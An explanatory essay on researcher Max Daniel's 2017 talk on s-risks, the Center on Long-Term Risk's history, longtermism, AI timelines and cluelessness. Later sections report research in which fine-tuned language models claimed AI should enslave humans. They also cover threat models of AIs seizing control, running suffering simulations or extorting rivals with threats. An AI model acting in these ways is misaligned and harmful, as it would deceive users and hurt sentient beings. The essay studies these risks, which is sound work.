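# Max Daniel on s-risks, longtermism and AI strategy

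## Who is Max Daniel, and where does his work on s-risks come from?

Max Daniel is a researcher and grantmaker in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with limited resources. He has a master's degree in mathematics from Heidelberg University. In 2017 he gave a talk on s-risks on behalf of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small group that focused mainly on them. S-risks are risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. He later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and for the philosopher Will MacAskill. Since November 2022 he has worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving.

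### The ideas he started from

Effective altruists compare causes as well as charities. They ask whether another dollar does more good against malaria, factory farming or an engineered pandemic, and in principle they commit to none of these in advance. Many have come to accept longtermism, the view that the value of our actions depends mainly on their effects on the very long-term future. The argument rests largely on how many people could live in the future. If civilisation survives and spreads into space, almost everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, and slightly improving their lives could outweigh anything we do for people alive now.

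That makes catastrophes without recovery look especially bad. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An asteroid that kills everyone would count, as would a permanent world dictatorship. The definition is less helpful for a vast, long-lasting future full of misery, because it leaves "potential" undefined.

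People who hold suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods, worry about that kind of future. Most of these views allow that other things matter too. People who hold them often believe that adding a miserable person to the world makes it worse, but adding a happy one does not make it better. Tranquilism, a more radical version, is the view that an experience is fine as long as nothing in it is bothersome, and that pleasure has value only as a means. To someone with views like these, a future with trillions of people is not obviously good.

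### The Foundational Research Institute

Volunteers founded FRI, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, in July 2013. According to the Center's *Transparency* page, it had no expenses that year and spent $28,422 in 2014. FRI became a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Berlin-based charity that also raised money for other charities, some of it from professional poker players. For 2018 the foundation budgeted 318,188 Swiss francs for FRI, a third of its total spending, and planned for five to nine full-time staff.

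The Foundation wanted FRI to use this money to work out which causes matter most from a suffering-focused point of view, so that donors and people choosing careers would get better advice. It also wanted FRI to publicise s-risks, hoping that academics and other organisations would take up the research themselves. FRI therefore did both research and advocacy, as the Foundation itself said.

Brian Tomasik, a data scientist who has written more than a hundred essays on reducing suffering, laid much of the groundwork. The earliest paper on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page is his 2009 paper on the suffering of wild animals, which came out four years before FRI existed. Tomasik argued that advocates should consider shifting their attention toward wild animals because they vastly outnumber animals on factory farms.

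In 2011 Tomasik applied similar reasoning to space, arguing that colonising it would probably increase total suffering. Because many people want humanity to spread, he thought it wiser for those who care about suffering to help make an intergalactic future good if it happens than to try to stop it. The group kept this preference for compromise. In essays from 2013 and 2014, Tomasik defended it at length and also considered whether subroutines inside a future superintelligence, or artificial agents trained by reward and punishment, might suffer.

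By 2016 AI had become the central concern. Lukas Gloor, another FRI researcher, argued that a smarter-than-human AI would be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals, so anyone who hopes to influence the very long run should look at how AI turns out. He added that AI failures could differ enormously in how much suffering they involve, and that preventing the worst ones was more neglected than pursuing the best outcome.

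David Althaus and Gloor made the general case in an essay the same year. They complained that Bostrom's definition of existential risk lumps extinction together with outcomes that many people would consider far worse. To distinguish s-risks from existential risks, they imagined a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals, in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The event is an s-risk but hardly an existential risk, because there are still ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one and humanity's potential is more or less intact.

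Their main argument depends on what they called a normative exchange rate, which is how much happiness it takes, by your own values, to make up for a given amount of suffering. Preventing extinction is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering is higher than that rate. If the expected ratio is 100 to 1, someone who weighs a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering equally should want humanity to survive. Someone who requires 1,000 units of happiness per unit of suffering should work on making the bad futures less likely rather than on survival as such.

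Althaus and Gloor thought that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering, plausibly by quite a bit, if the two are weighted equally. But they disputed the confidence of some prominent effective altruists, who had privately put the ratio at a million to one.

They described several ways astronomical suffering could come about. A powerful AI that is indifferent to suffering might run simulations containing sentient minds, or build worker machines that suffer. It might also threaten to create suffering to extort a more compassionate rival. Each of these may be improbable, but only one has to happen. To illustrate with invented numbers, ten independent routes with a 2% chance each would give about an 18% chance that at least one happens.

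That arithmetic is fine if the routes are reasonably independent, but most of these pass through the same event, an AI without compassion taking control. Althaus and Gloor also admitted in a footnote that the same indifferent processes could create happy minds by accident. They had two answers. First, the expected harm is more likely to outweigh the expected benefit if you give preventing suffering even somewhat more weight. Second, there are probably far fewer ways to arrange matter into something people would value highly than into something horrible. The first answer assumes a slightly suffering-focused ethics. The second doesn't, but it is a guess about the space of possible minds, and nobody has a good way to check it.

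Shortly before Daniel's talk, Kaj Sotala and Gloor published a 2017 paper arguing that suffering risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and that a superintelligent AI could prevent them as well as cause them.

### What Daniel did there

The Effective Altruism Foundation claimed in its *Annual Review 2017* to have "developed and introduced" the concept of s-risks that year. This is somewhat generous, since the 2016 essay already contained the idea and credited Tomasik with having essentially coined the term. The idea first found an audience in 2017, and Daniel had a lot to do with that. He introduced himself as FRI's representative in *S-risks* (2017), the written version of his talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference in Boston. According to the Foundation, the subject then received considerable attention within the movement, and Oxford's new Global Priorities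 Institute cited FRI's work in its research agenda.

His job at the Foundation included running FRI. The annual review credits the year's research publications to Sotala, Gloor, Caspar Oesterheld and others, and mentions Daniel mostly for speaking. He lectured on the AI safety landscape at a workshop in Zurich, co-taught a seminar on effective altruism for more than 120 scholarship students, and joined the economist Robin Hanson on a panel about how progress in AI will change the world. (The 2020 EA Forum post "Some thoughts on the EA Munich // Robin Hanson incident" is not Daniel's: its author was Aaron Gertler, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it is absent from the list of posts under Daniel's username, Max_Daniel.)

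So he looks more like FRI's manager and public voice than one of its theorists. His only 2017 post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, is the text of the talk. His next post, in November 2018, was a long literature review on whether funders should sometimes give out money at random, a topic unrelated to s-risks.

FRI was later reorganized. In *Our plans for 2019*, the Effective Altruism Foundation decided to hand most of its community building to other groups and concentrate on the worst risks of astronomical suffering from advanced AI. The team moved to London in late 2019. According to *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, a report by the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Foundation merged all its s-risk work, including FRI, into the Center in 2020, when the Center had about ten full-time staff. At the end of 2021, the Center's operations moved to an independent British charity.

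### Oxford, and then grantmaking

Daniel next worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he joined the first cohort of the Research Scholars Programme and later helped run it as a project manager. He then became chief of staff to MacAskill for *What We Owe The Future* (2022), which argues for longtermism to a general audience. He also chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the movement. He kept working for the Fund for a while after he moved to Open Philanthropy in November 2022, since the posts listed under Max_Daniel include the Fund's grant recommendations of June 2023.

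He has held at least three positions at Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Max Daniel* page once listed him as a Senior Program Associate on the team that builds up the field of global catastrophic risks. He later became chief of staff, and still described himself that way after the name change. Coefficient Giving's page now lists him as a Senior Program Officer for "Short Timelines Special Projects". "Short timelines" refers to the expectation that transformative AI, with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, will arrive soon.

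Daniel holds two other roles besides his job. Both appear to be unpaid, though neither organisation mentions pay. Forethought's *Max Daniel* page gives his title as Chair, but the biography on it still describes him as chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. The page is therefore out of date and is weaker evidence of his current role. Forethought is a research nonprofit in Oxford that studies how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. MacAskill is a senior research fellow there, according to Forethought's *About us* page.

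Daniel is also a trustee of his old institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Charity Commission's *Trustees Center on Long-Term Risk* dates his appointment to 13 September 2021, and the institute's *Team* page still lists him on the board. Stefan Torges, who taught that student seminar with Daniel in 2017, is a fellow trustee and also works at Forethought.

### Where he stands on suffering-focused ethics

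Max Daniel is still a board member of the Center, but he writes in his Forum profile that he does not endorse its "'suffering-focused' stance on ethics".

There appears to be no public explanation of when or why he arrived at this position, and it may not be a change of mind. He was speaking for an organisation in 2017, so what he said then is weak evidence of his private ethics. The only firm evidence is one sentence in a profile, which is too little to support a story of conversion and loss of faith.

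The Center on Long-Term Risk summarises its charitable purposes as education about emerging technologies and any other charitable purposes the trustees choose, in particular grantmaking. A trustee can support those purposes without sharing the staff's ethics. And on almost any moral view on which suffering is bad, astronomical suffering is very bad. Althaus and Gloor made this point in 2016, when they argued that s-risks should matter to people for whom suffering is one concern among many.

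Without suffering-focused ethics, it is harder to justify prioritising s-risks over extinction. If happiness and suffering count equally, and the future has the favourable ratio of happiness to suffering that Althaus and Gloor granted, helping humanity survive seems good on its face. You would then need another reason to put s-risks first, such as that they are much easier to reduce or that far fewer people work on them.

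Daniel seems to value human survival. When he was asked on the Forum whether he still believed that some ways of reducing the risk of human extinction are "robustly positive", he replied that he basically did, at least from a strictly consequentialist perspective. He added that he meant only that such actions exist. A particular attempt to prevent extinction could still fail, or make extinction more likely.

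## Are s-risks the worst existential risks, and should we work on them?

In his 2017 talk in Boston, Daniel wanted to explain s-risks to an audience that mostly hadn't heard of them, and to persuade some listeners to work on them. The talk exists as a text based on his notes and as a transcript, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, which includes audience questions.

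Daniel began with a story from the TV series Black Mirror, in which people can copy human minds into small computers. A man called Matt has to get one of these copies, Greta, to run her owner's house. When she refuses, Matt speeds up her time so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel thought this exact story would almost certainly never happen. He used it because Greta is a digital mind, and because Matt has nothing against her and just wants her to do the job.

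### What counts as an s-risk

Daniel compared s-risks with other risks on two axes borrowed from Bostrom, scope and severity. Scope is the number of individuals affected, from one person up to everyone alive plus all future generations. Severity is how bad the outcome is for each individual. A fatal car crash is severe but has a small scope. Lifelong torture is arguably more severe than death, and so is the life of a battery hen, if you think the hen would be better off never having existed. Human extinction has an enormous scope, because it removes everything of value from all future generations.

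S-risks are greater in both scope and severity. They are about as severe as factory farming, but they could affect sentient beings across much of the universe. Daniel said he called them the worst existential risks because he had defined them to have the largest scope and the greatest severity. The talk's title is therefore true by definition and is not evidence of how likely s-risks are.

Daniel's written version of the talk gives two definitions of an s-risk. The one in the talk compares an outcome's suffering with all the suffering on Earth so far. A note at the top uses the definition from Althaus and Gloor's 2016 essay, which requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering. The same event can meet one definition but not the other. Suppose we expect the future to contain a million times as much suffering as Earth's history. An event that adds a thousand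 times Earth's total so far is an s-risk on the first definition, but it raises the expected total by only 0.1%, so it probably isn't one on the second.

Both definitions leave out some terrible futures. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* gives the example of a global dictatorship that nobody can escape or reform. It would count as an s-risk only if the suffering it caused became astronomical, for instance by spreading to other planets.

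Daniel called s-risks a subclass of existential risks, but he admitted that this depends on how you read Bostrom's definition. In a passage revised in June 2019, he imagined a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, which would clearly be an s-risk come true. But someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could say that humanity had reached its full potential and so avoided an existential catastrophe.

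The same person would prefer this universe to an empty one, so they would consider extinction the worse outcome overall, even though the victims in the bad quarter suffer more than anyone would from extinction. This makes it hard to call s-risks the "worst" existential risks. The map has no axis for whatever else the future contains.

### Why the worst risk need not come first

Daniel presented and rejected the argument that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do because they are the worst risks. Scope and severity determine how bad an outcome would be, but to decide what to work on, you also need to know how probable the outcome is, how tractable it is (how much we can do about it) and how neglected it is (how few people are already working on it).

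He also considered a reading of the first premise on which our values give us a special reason to avert the worst outcomes, however unlikely they are. He thought values could give someone substantial or even decisive reasons to focus on s-risks. But even then, working on a risk would be pointless if it had zero probability or if nobody could reduce it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cosmic catastrophe would be 1,000 units bad and has a 0.1% chance of happening, while extinction would be 100 units bad and has a 5% chance. Suppose also that $10 million would remove one hundredth of either risk.

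- Spent on extinction, the money prevents 100 × 5% × 1% = 0.05 units of expected harm.
- Spent on the cosmic catastrophe, it prevents 1,000 × 0.1% × 1% = 0.01 units.

The worse risk is the lower priority by a factor of five. Now suppose hardly anyone works on the cosmic catastrophe, so cheap opportunities remain and the same money removes a tenth of the risk. That prevents 0.1 units, twice as much as the extinction work, so the cosmic catastrophe becomes the higher priority even though neither outcome has become better or worse.

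### Are s-risks nearly as likely as extinction from AI?

Daniel claimed that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by superintelligent AI. He chose this comparison because many in the audience already took AI extinction seriously.

He admitted that he had at first found the idea absurd, wondering why we should worry about suffering across galaxies when we can't even send people to Mars. He answered that people judge probability partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they underestimate events without precedent. This is a fair warning, but the same bias can also make people overestimate a risk. A vivid story about a woman trapped in a computer makes a scenario easier to imagine, so it feels more likely.

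His positive case depends on two technologies. One is artificial sentience, the capacity of something other than a biological animal to have experiences, including suffering. Daniel said that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow this in principle, and that researchers had already drawn up a roadmap for emulating a whole human brain. When a listener asked why anyone should care about a mind on a chip, Daniel suggested imagining that your neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do the same work, which makes it hard to say at what point you would stop mattering.

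The other technology is superintelligent AI, which could colonise space and run minds in huge numbers.

Daniel agreed that people are very unlikely to build an AI with the goal of causing suffering, or to deliberately mass-produce suffering AIs. But he thought these scenarios were a tiny part of the problem, because these technologies could also lead to suffering in two other ways.

The first is accident. Early sentient AIs might be "voiceless", able to suffer but unable to tell us, like many animals. We could make enormous numbers of them without noticing anything wrong. A paperclip maximiser, the standard thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, might also create the sentient simulations and suffering workers that Althaus and Gloor had warned of. In Daniel's version, the simulations could help it learn about paperclip production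 or estimate its chance of meeting aliens, and the workers could learn from pain, as we learn not to touch a hot plate.

The second is conflict. When agents compete for the same resources, they may hurt each other, or threaten to, even though they would all prefer a world without the suffering. Countries at war rarely value bloodshed for its own sake. Factory farming is Daniel's other historical example of suffering without evil intent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* puts the number of land animals killed for meat in 2020 at about 70 billion.

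Daniel also stressed that concern about s-risks is not a Pascal's wager, the argument that hell is so bad you should try to avoid it however unlikely it is. Pascal relied on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, with no good reason to think its hell more probable than any rival hell. Worries about s-risks rest instead on scientific theories and general knowledge of the world, which in principle let us assign probabilities to possible futures and find that s-risks get a non-negligible share.

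I don't think this fully answers the charge, because he never gave the share. An argument with respectable scientific premises can still end with a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous harm.

### The extra conditions

The main problem with the comparison is that an s-risk requires more things to go wrong. To cause one, the paperclip maximiser has to take control, create sentient minds, make them suffer severely, and do so on a cosmic scale. Even a few extra steps can make an s-risk much less likely than the takeover, though Daniel said in the talk that we need "only few additional assumptions". If each of the last three steps has a 50% chance, given the steps before it, the s-risk is one eighth as likely as the takeover. At 10% each, it is one thousandth as likely. Both percentages are invented.

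However, a takeover doesn't guarantee extinction either, since an AI might leave some humans alive. Some s-risks also don't require a takeover, because humans could stay in charge and spread voiceless sentient AIs through space. These routes add to the total probability of s-risks, although each depends on its own conditions.

Daniel fell back on the claim that anyone who worries about AI-related existential risk but not s-risks has the burden of proof. He was right that such a person already accepts most of the technological assumptions and should give a reason for the difference. But the extra conditions that s-risks require are a reason. Once someone has pointed to them, anyone who claims that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" has to estimate how demanding those conditions are, which Daniel didn't do.

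One listener asked Daniel why a superintelligence would make minds that suffer rather than minds that feel nothing. Daniel replied that AI systems often learn from reward signals, and that this might still be true when they are sentient. He added that people who can't feel pain have great difficulty avoiding injury. He did not claim that the algorithms of 2017 suffered to any large extent. His reply makes suffering workers conceivable, but as far as anyone knows, a reward signal can guide learning without hurting. The Center on Long-Term Risk leaves the question open. It says an s-risk from this cause is unlikely by default if it turns out to be very easy to design digital workers that don't suffer.

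The Center, as FRI is now called, is also more cautious than he was about probability. Its guide says that the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than human extinction. It mentions two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. But it argues that technological progress could make space settlement possible and leave powerful agents better able to cause vast suffering, if they have an incentive to. The guide's claim about the worst s-risks doesn't flatly contradict Daniel, who was talking about all s-risks, but the argument for making s-risks a priority relies heavily on the worst ones.

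The evidence on sentience has changed a little since 2017. The Center for AI Safety reports that language models have a measurable internal structure that separates experiences that are "good" for them from "bad" ones, and that this structure affects their behaviour and becomes more coherent in larger models. This doesn't prove that the models feel anything, but it suggests that being "voiceless" was the wrong worry for this kind of AI. Language models can describe distress fluently, but it is hard to know whether to believe them because they learned to write from us.

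### Does it depend on your ethics?

Daniel hoped everyone could agree that preventing s-risks is good, since all plausible moral views count severe suffering as bad. A listener wondered about beings who would rather exist even though their experiences are mostly negative. Daniel said there are often prudential reasons to respect such preferences. But he found it implausible that no amount of suffering could be worse than nonexistence, because most of us would choose an hour of dreamless sleep over an hour of torture.

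Agreeing that something is good doesn't make it a priority, though. In the invented example above, I assumed that the cosmic catastrophe was ten times as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks extinction would forfeit trillions of happy lives may consider the two much closer in badness, and the s-risk's low probability would then make preventing extinction the higher priority. The Center's guide accepts that under classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, securing a flourishing future can come before reducing s-risks if the s-risks are improbable enough.

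*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* repeats Althaus and Gloor's reply that you don't need a suffering-focused view to care about s-risks, and extends it to deontological and virtue-based ethics. This makes s-risks a shared concern, but it doesn't establish how they rank among existential risks.

Moral uncertainty gives a better argument. People with different moral views disagree about what is good but mostly agree that severe suffering is bad, so if you are unsure which view is right, preventing suffering looks like a safe choice. But MacAskill has used moral uncertainty to argue for preventing extinction, because if humanity survives, our descendants can work out what matters and act on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk answers that they may never get the chance, because AIs may have taken control by then, or humans may have settled space before doing much moral reflection and be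 too far apart to coordinate. This is a good reason to care about more than survival, but extinction would also take away that chance.

Another question is whether to focus on the very worst futures or on making typical ones less bad. Daniel pointed to wars and diseases, where a few extreme cases account for much of the harm, and thought future suffering might follow the same pattern. The Center similarly argues that moving from a worst-case future to a median one might prevent many times more suffering than moving from a median future to one with no suffering.

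A more basic objection is that nobody can predict what will reduce suffering in the distant future. The Center's answer is to look for states that would last a very long time, such as a world run by an AI that has locked in its goals. You then only have to predict what in the near term would lead us into one such state rather than another. But you still have to know which of these states is more prone to s-risks, which the guide admits might be very hard.

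### What he thought would help

Daniel said that reducing s-risks was "at least minimally tractable" because some people were already doing it. Some technical AI safety and AI policy work reduces both extinction risk and s-risks, but the overlap is imperfect. He gave the toy example of a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. This would do little to prevent extinction, but it would end any long-lasting suffering the AI was causing. In the spoken version, he imagined ensuring that an AI we lose control of at least doesn't create sentient simulations or subprograms.

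On the policy side, he suggested making it less likely that many AIs will compete for power. International cooperation might prevent arms races, and getting people to care about artificial minds might protect those minds later. He also wanted research into which of these interventions work best, and such research was much of FRI's work.

Disaster shelters and pandemic prevention were not on the list. They may help humanity survive, but to a first approximation they don't change how the future goes if it does. They can also raise the chance of an s-risk, which matters to people whose main concern is suffering. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pandemic prevention raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 91%, and that 1% of the futures in which we survive contain an s-risk. The chance of an s-risk rises from 0.90% to 0.91%. People who expect the future to be good will gladly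 accept that increase.

The Center has since become warier of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what humans intend. Its guide concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks. Alignment could give a sadistic dictator a powerful tool. It could also narrowly fail. An AI with no interest in sentient beings mostly has no reason to hurt them, but an AI taught to care about suffering could, through one error, end up maximising it. The guide mentions a harmless precedent at OpenAI, where a bug caused a language model to maximise the outputs that people rated poorly instead of minimising them. Even getting people to care about more kinds of minds could backfire if they then create vast numbers of these minds and some are miserable.

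### The field in 2025 and 2026

In 2017 Daniel said that, as far as he knew, FRI was the only effective altruist organisation that explicitly focused on s-risks. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* now lists two, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering.

He also hoped that s-risks could win support as AI safety had. Ten years earlier, he said, people had ridiculed worries about superintelligence, but now Bill Gates was endorsing a book about it. So far s-risks have not had the same success. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) was trying to raise $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, after a year in which its executive director stepped down and one of his two replacements left.

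The Center on Long-Term Risk's present research differs from the 2017 talk most clearly on evil intent. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* is "primarily concerned" with the deliberate creation of suffering. Part of this contrast is only about wording, because Daniel's conflict route already included cases like Matt's, who hurts Greta deliberately without being a sadist. Mia Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, an earlier plan for the Center, also concentrated on suffering caused deliberately during conflicts between AIs. But the newer agenda goes beyond conflict and covers spite, sadism and a taste for punishment in the AIs themselves, whereas Daniel had set aside AIs that want suffering for its own sake.

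Some evidence supports the change. Jan Betley and colleagues, including researchers at the Center, trained language models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on unrelated questions, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, as many as 50% of responses were misaligned in some cases. Anders Cairns Woodruff later got a similar effect from GPT-4.1 by training it only on unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture, with 15.9% of its answers misaligned on average. So malicious-sounding behaviour can appear without anyone asking for it. This behaviour falls far short of an AI wanting to fill galaxies with suffering, but it makes Daniel's "very unlikely" look less certain.

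The Center also works on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which you ask for the unwanted trait during training and drop the request afterwards. In one toy experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. When researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model afterwards used capitals but still answered in English. However, Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues reported in 2026 that prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring the unwanted trait back.

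The Center's other agenda addresses Daniel's conflict route. He suggested avoiding a world of many competing AIs, whereas the Center now tries to make their bargaining less dangerous. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each irrevocably commit to demanding 60% of some resource before either can see the other's commitment. The demands are incompatible, so they fight. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For instance, the AIs could agree in advance to simulate a war if talks fail and honour the result instead of fighting a real one.

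They may not agree to this. If conflict becomes less damaging, each side may be tempted to demand more, and a side that expects this may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni also thinks that advanced AIs will probably use such arrangements without our help. The Center's work matters in the remaining cases, where AIs or their developers mistakenly rule out these arrangements early on. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from ever changing its goals without human approval. If no human were available when a threat arose, the AI couldn't make a harmless change that would have deflected the threat.

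In 2017 Daniel said that we did not yet understand very well how best to reduce s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk still studies this question in a research programme called "strategic readiness". One of its aims for 2026 was to work out under what conditions the Center could safely put its work on personas and bargaining into practice.

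## How did he think longtermists should approach AI?

In his 2017 talk, Daniel warned that AI might cause suffering on a cosmic scale. He later made a case for working on AI that doesn't mention s-risks, in a short note on the quick-takes page of his Forum account, Max_Daniel. The note was originally part of an application. According to the account's list of posts, the page opened on 13 December 2019, so he posted the note then or later. One reader replied that the recent successes of deep reinforcement learning had impressed him, which suggests that it wasn't much later.

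### The 20% estimate

Daniel put the chance of transformative AI this century at about 20%. If it did come, he thought there was about a 40% chance that it would be our best way to influence the long-term future. Together, these estimates give about an 8% chance that both happen. He thought this was worth betting on. An unlikely bet can be reasonable if the alternatives are worse, and he counted work on AI among longtermists' few best options.

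He called these views "impressions", meaning what he thought before taking other people's opinions into account. He knew he was less confident than the typical longtermist in effective altruism, so deferring to his peers would presumably have raised his 20%. The figure reflects how convincing he found the arguments himself, and may not be the probability he would have used to make a decision.

He took the prospect seriously mostly because of broad trends rather than any detailed account of how someone would build such a system. People have automated more and more tasks at falling cost, and he knew of no convincing argument that this would stop before machines could do every task more cheaply than humans. Researchers had at least moderate incentives to find and publish such an argument, so its absence was some evidence that the trend would continue. Expert surveys and trend extrapolations,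 which he considered weak but independent evidence, also suggested that full automation might come this century.

Daniel's reason for thinking that full automation would matter as much as the Industrial Revolution came from models of economic growth. An economy can't quickly raise more human workers, but if machines do all the work, it can use its output to build more machines. He cited models by Robin Hanson, William Nordhaus, and Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which full automation permanently raises the growth rate, at least under some assumptions. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At a hypothetical 30%, it would double in less than three. Daniel also thought that another acceleration this century would be consistent with Hanson's extrapolations from growth rates in the distant past.

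He claimed only that all this made a fairly robust case for transformative AI this century "not being wildly implausible". He was less sure than most longtermists that technological progress would ever produce it, or that anyone could yet foresee a specific way to make it go better. Even if both were true, he was less sure than most that shaping it would be the most cost-effective option. He said this was because he started from different assumptions and had often found the published arguments, including some by staff at the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, less convincing than he expected.

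In another quick take, he criticised one argument for a sudden leap in AI capabilities, though he wasn't sure anyone had made it. The argument is that editing code is much easier than brain surgery, so advanced AIs will improve themselves much more easily than humans can. Daniel replied that code may be easy to edit only because current programs are so much simpler than a human mind. An AI as complicated as a brain might be just as hard to modify. Commenters pointed out that you can copy an AI, test many changes in parallel and get results sooner than from, say, an education reform. Daniel agreed that the feedback would probably be faster, but thought that slow real-world tests or even more opaque thinking could cancel the advantage.

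Daniel's colleague Ben Garfinkel had similar doubts and priorities. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he said that he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* very compelling but still regarded AI safety and governance as high priorities.

The reader who mentioned reinforcement learning was "really surprised" by the 20%, because it was so far from what Daniel's peers believed. He asked why Daniel gave so little weight to arguments about the technology itself. Besides reinforcement learning, he pointed to a growing understanding of how the human mind computes. He had also read lists of capacities that AI lacked and noticed that researchers were working on most of them. Daniel doesn't appear to have replied.

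Later evidence has favoured the reader's side. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. The length of task they could complete at that rate had been doubling about every seven months, and newer models can handle much longer ones. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so an AI that does them well may still be unable to do many other jobs. But 74 years of the century remain, and anyone defending 20% today would need an argument for why automation will stop short, which Daniel couldn't find.

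Daniel doesn't appear to have published a newer estimate. His current job involves short timelines, but we can't infer his forecast from that, because he was already willing to bet on transformative AI when he thought it unlikely.

### Complex cluelessness

Daniel also favoured AI because he doubted that longtermists had good reasons for most of the other things they might do. He thought that the indirect effects of our actions are extremely hard to predict and that we can't assume they cancel out.

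In *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, Pablo (2019) shared a philosophy paper on this problem with the Forum, and Daniel explained his position at length in the comments. The idea comes from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who starts with an easy case. Helping an old lady across the road might set off a chain of events that ends with a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her. The two stories are equally plausible, so you can ignore both and help her.

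Cluelessness is complex when the stories don't match up like this. Greaves gives three conditions for comparing two acts:

- You have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first act would tend to be substantially better.
- You have other reasons to think the same of the second act.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

The standard example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets. The nets save lives, but studies conflict on whether saving lives makes the population larger or smaller. Population size affects economic growth, technology, the number of farmed animals and the risk of human extinction. Each of these effects could matter more than the lives saved, and we often don't know its direction.

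Andreas Mogensen's paper combines this with a permissive decision rule called maximality. You consider every set of probabilities that is reasonable given the evidence, and rule out an option only if some other option does better on all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donation for bednets does 10 units more good than one to the Make-A-Wish Foundation on one reasonable set of probabilities, and 5 units less on another. Neither charity does better on both, so the rule lets you give to either. If you weighted the two sets equally, bednets would come out 2.5 units ahead, but the evidence gives you no reason to weight them equally.

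Daniel agreed with this conclusion about the two charities. He wrote that consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter, gives no valid argument on its own for choosing bednets over Make-A-Wish. He thought giving 10% of your income to recommended charities is valuable almost entirely for what it signals and the norms it maintains, much like environmentalists turning off the lights when they leave a room. Stefan Schubert, another Forum user, wondered whether these benefits would survive if everyone knew they were the reason for giving. Daniel said this wasn't obvious.

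A commenter, Halstead, objected that the same reasoning would leave us clueless about our own interests, yet he still wouldn't walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. Daniel answered that your own life is much easier to manage. You notice when a job turns out badly and you can quit, but if a child you saved from drowning grows up to be a dictator, you probably can't do much about it. The good of the whole world, unlike one person's wellbeing, might also depend on strange considerations that nobody has thought of yet.

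MichaelA, another commenter, argued that Greaves's easy case isn't special. Someone who sees you help the old lady might become kinder and give more to charity, which could change the population and then the risk of extinction. This story has no exact counterpart in the other direction, so the old lady case also meets the conditions for complex cluelessness. He concluded that cases differ only in degree and that we should use expected value with whatever evidence we have, however slight. This is a good objection to a sharp line between simple and complex cluelessness, but it leaves open how to weigh such slight evidence. Daniel said in 2020 that his worry didn't depend much on the philosophical details, including whether a rational person must always have precise probabilities.

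### Does gaining influence escape the problem?

In October 2019 Daniel made two exceptions. He thought we are justified in expecting good results from avoiding human extinction and from acquiring resources for longtermist goals, though he said it would be a serious mistake to treat either as obvious.

In his note on AI, he applied the second exception. He wrote that increasing longtermists' relative influence is one of the very few strategies there are good reasons to consider net positive. He thought AI offered an unusually good opportunity to do this because longtermists had seen it coming before most other people. He called this advantage an "epistemic rent", meaning that those who prepare early can get into useful positions while these are still easy to get. He thought this reason for working on AI was much more robust than any particular story about how AI leads to catastrophe, even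 a broad one about AIs with the wrong values. The 2017 talk had relied on such stories.

Pablo similarly argued that if we don't yet know how to help the distant future, we can save our money and spend it once better evidence turns up. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a later Forum post, also counts learning how to acquire more resources as helpful.

But a commenter, reallyeli, asked why we should want to give future decision-makers more power. They may know more than we do, but they will also be able to make larger mistakes. Suppose that future longtermists will use extra money to do either some amount of good or an equal amount of harm. Giving them the money helps only if they choose well more than half the time. If we can't say whether they will, we are clueless again. Another commenter, Milan Griffes, warned that a growing pile of resources may attract groups with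 military and political power.

One advantage of saving is that people can leave the money alone while they still don't know what to do. Influence over AI is harder to keep in reserve. Someone who takes a senior job at an AI company has to make decisions from the first day, and may help the company go faster. So Daniel's strategy avoids the problem of cluelessness only if we can trust longtermists to use power better than the people they displace, and he offered little evidence in the note that we can.

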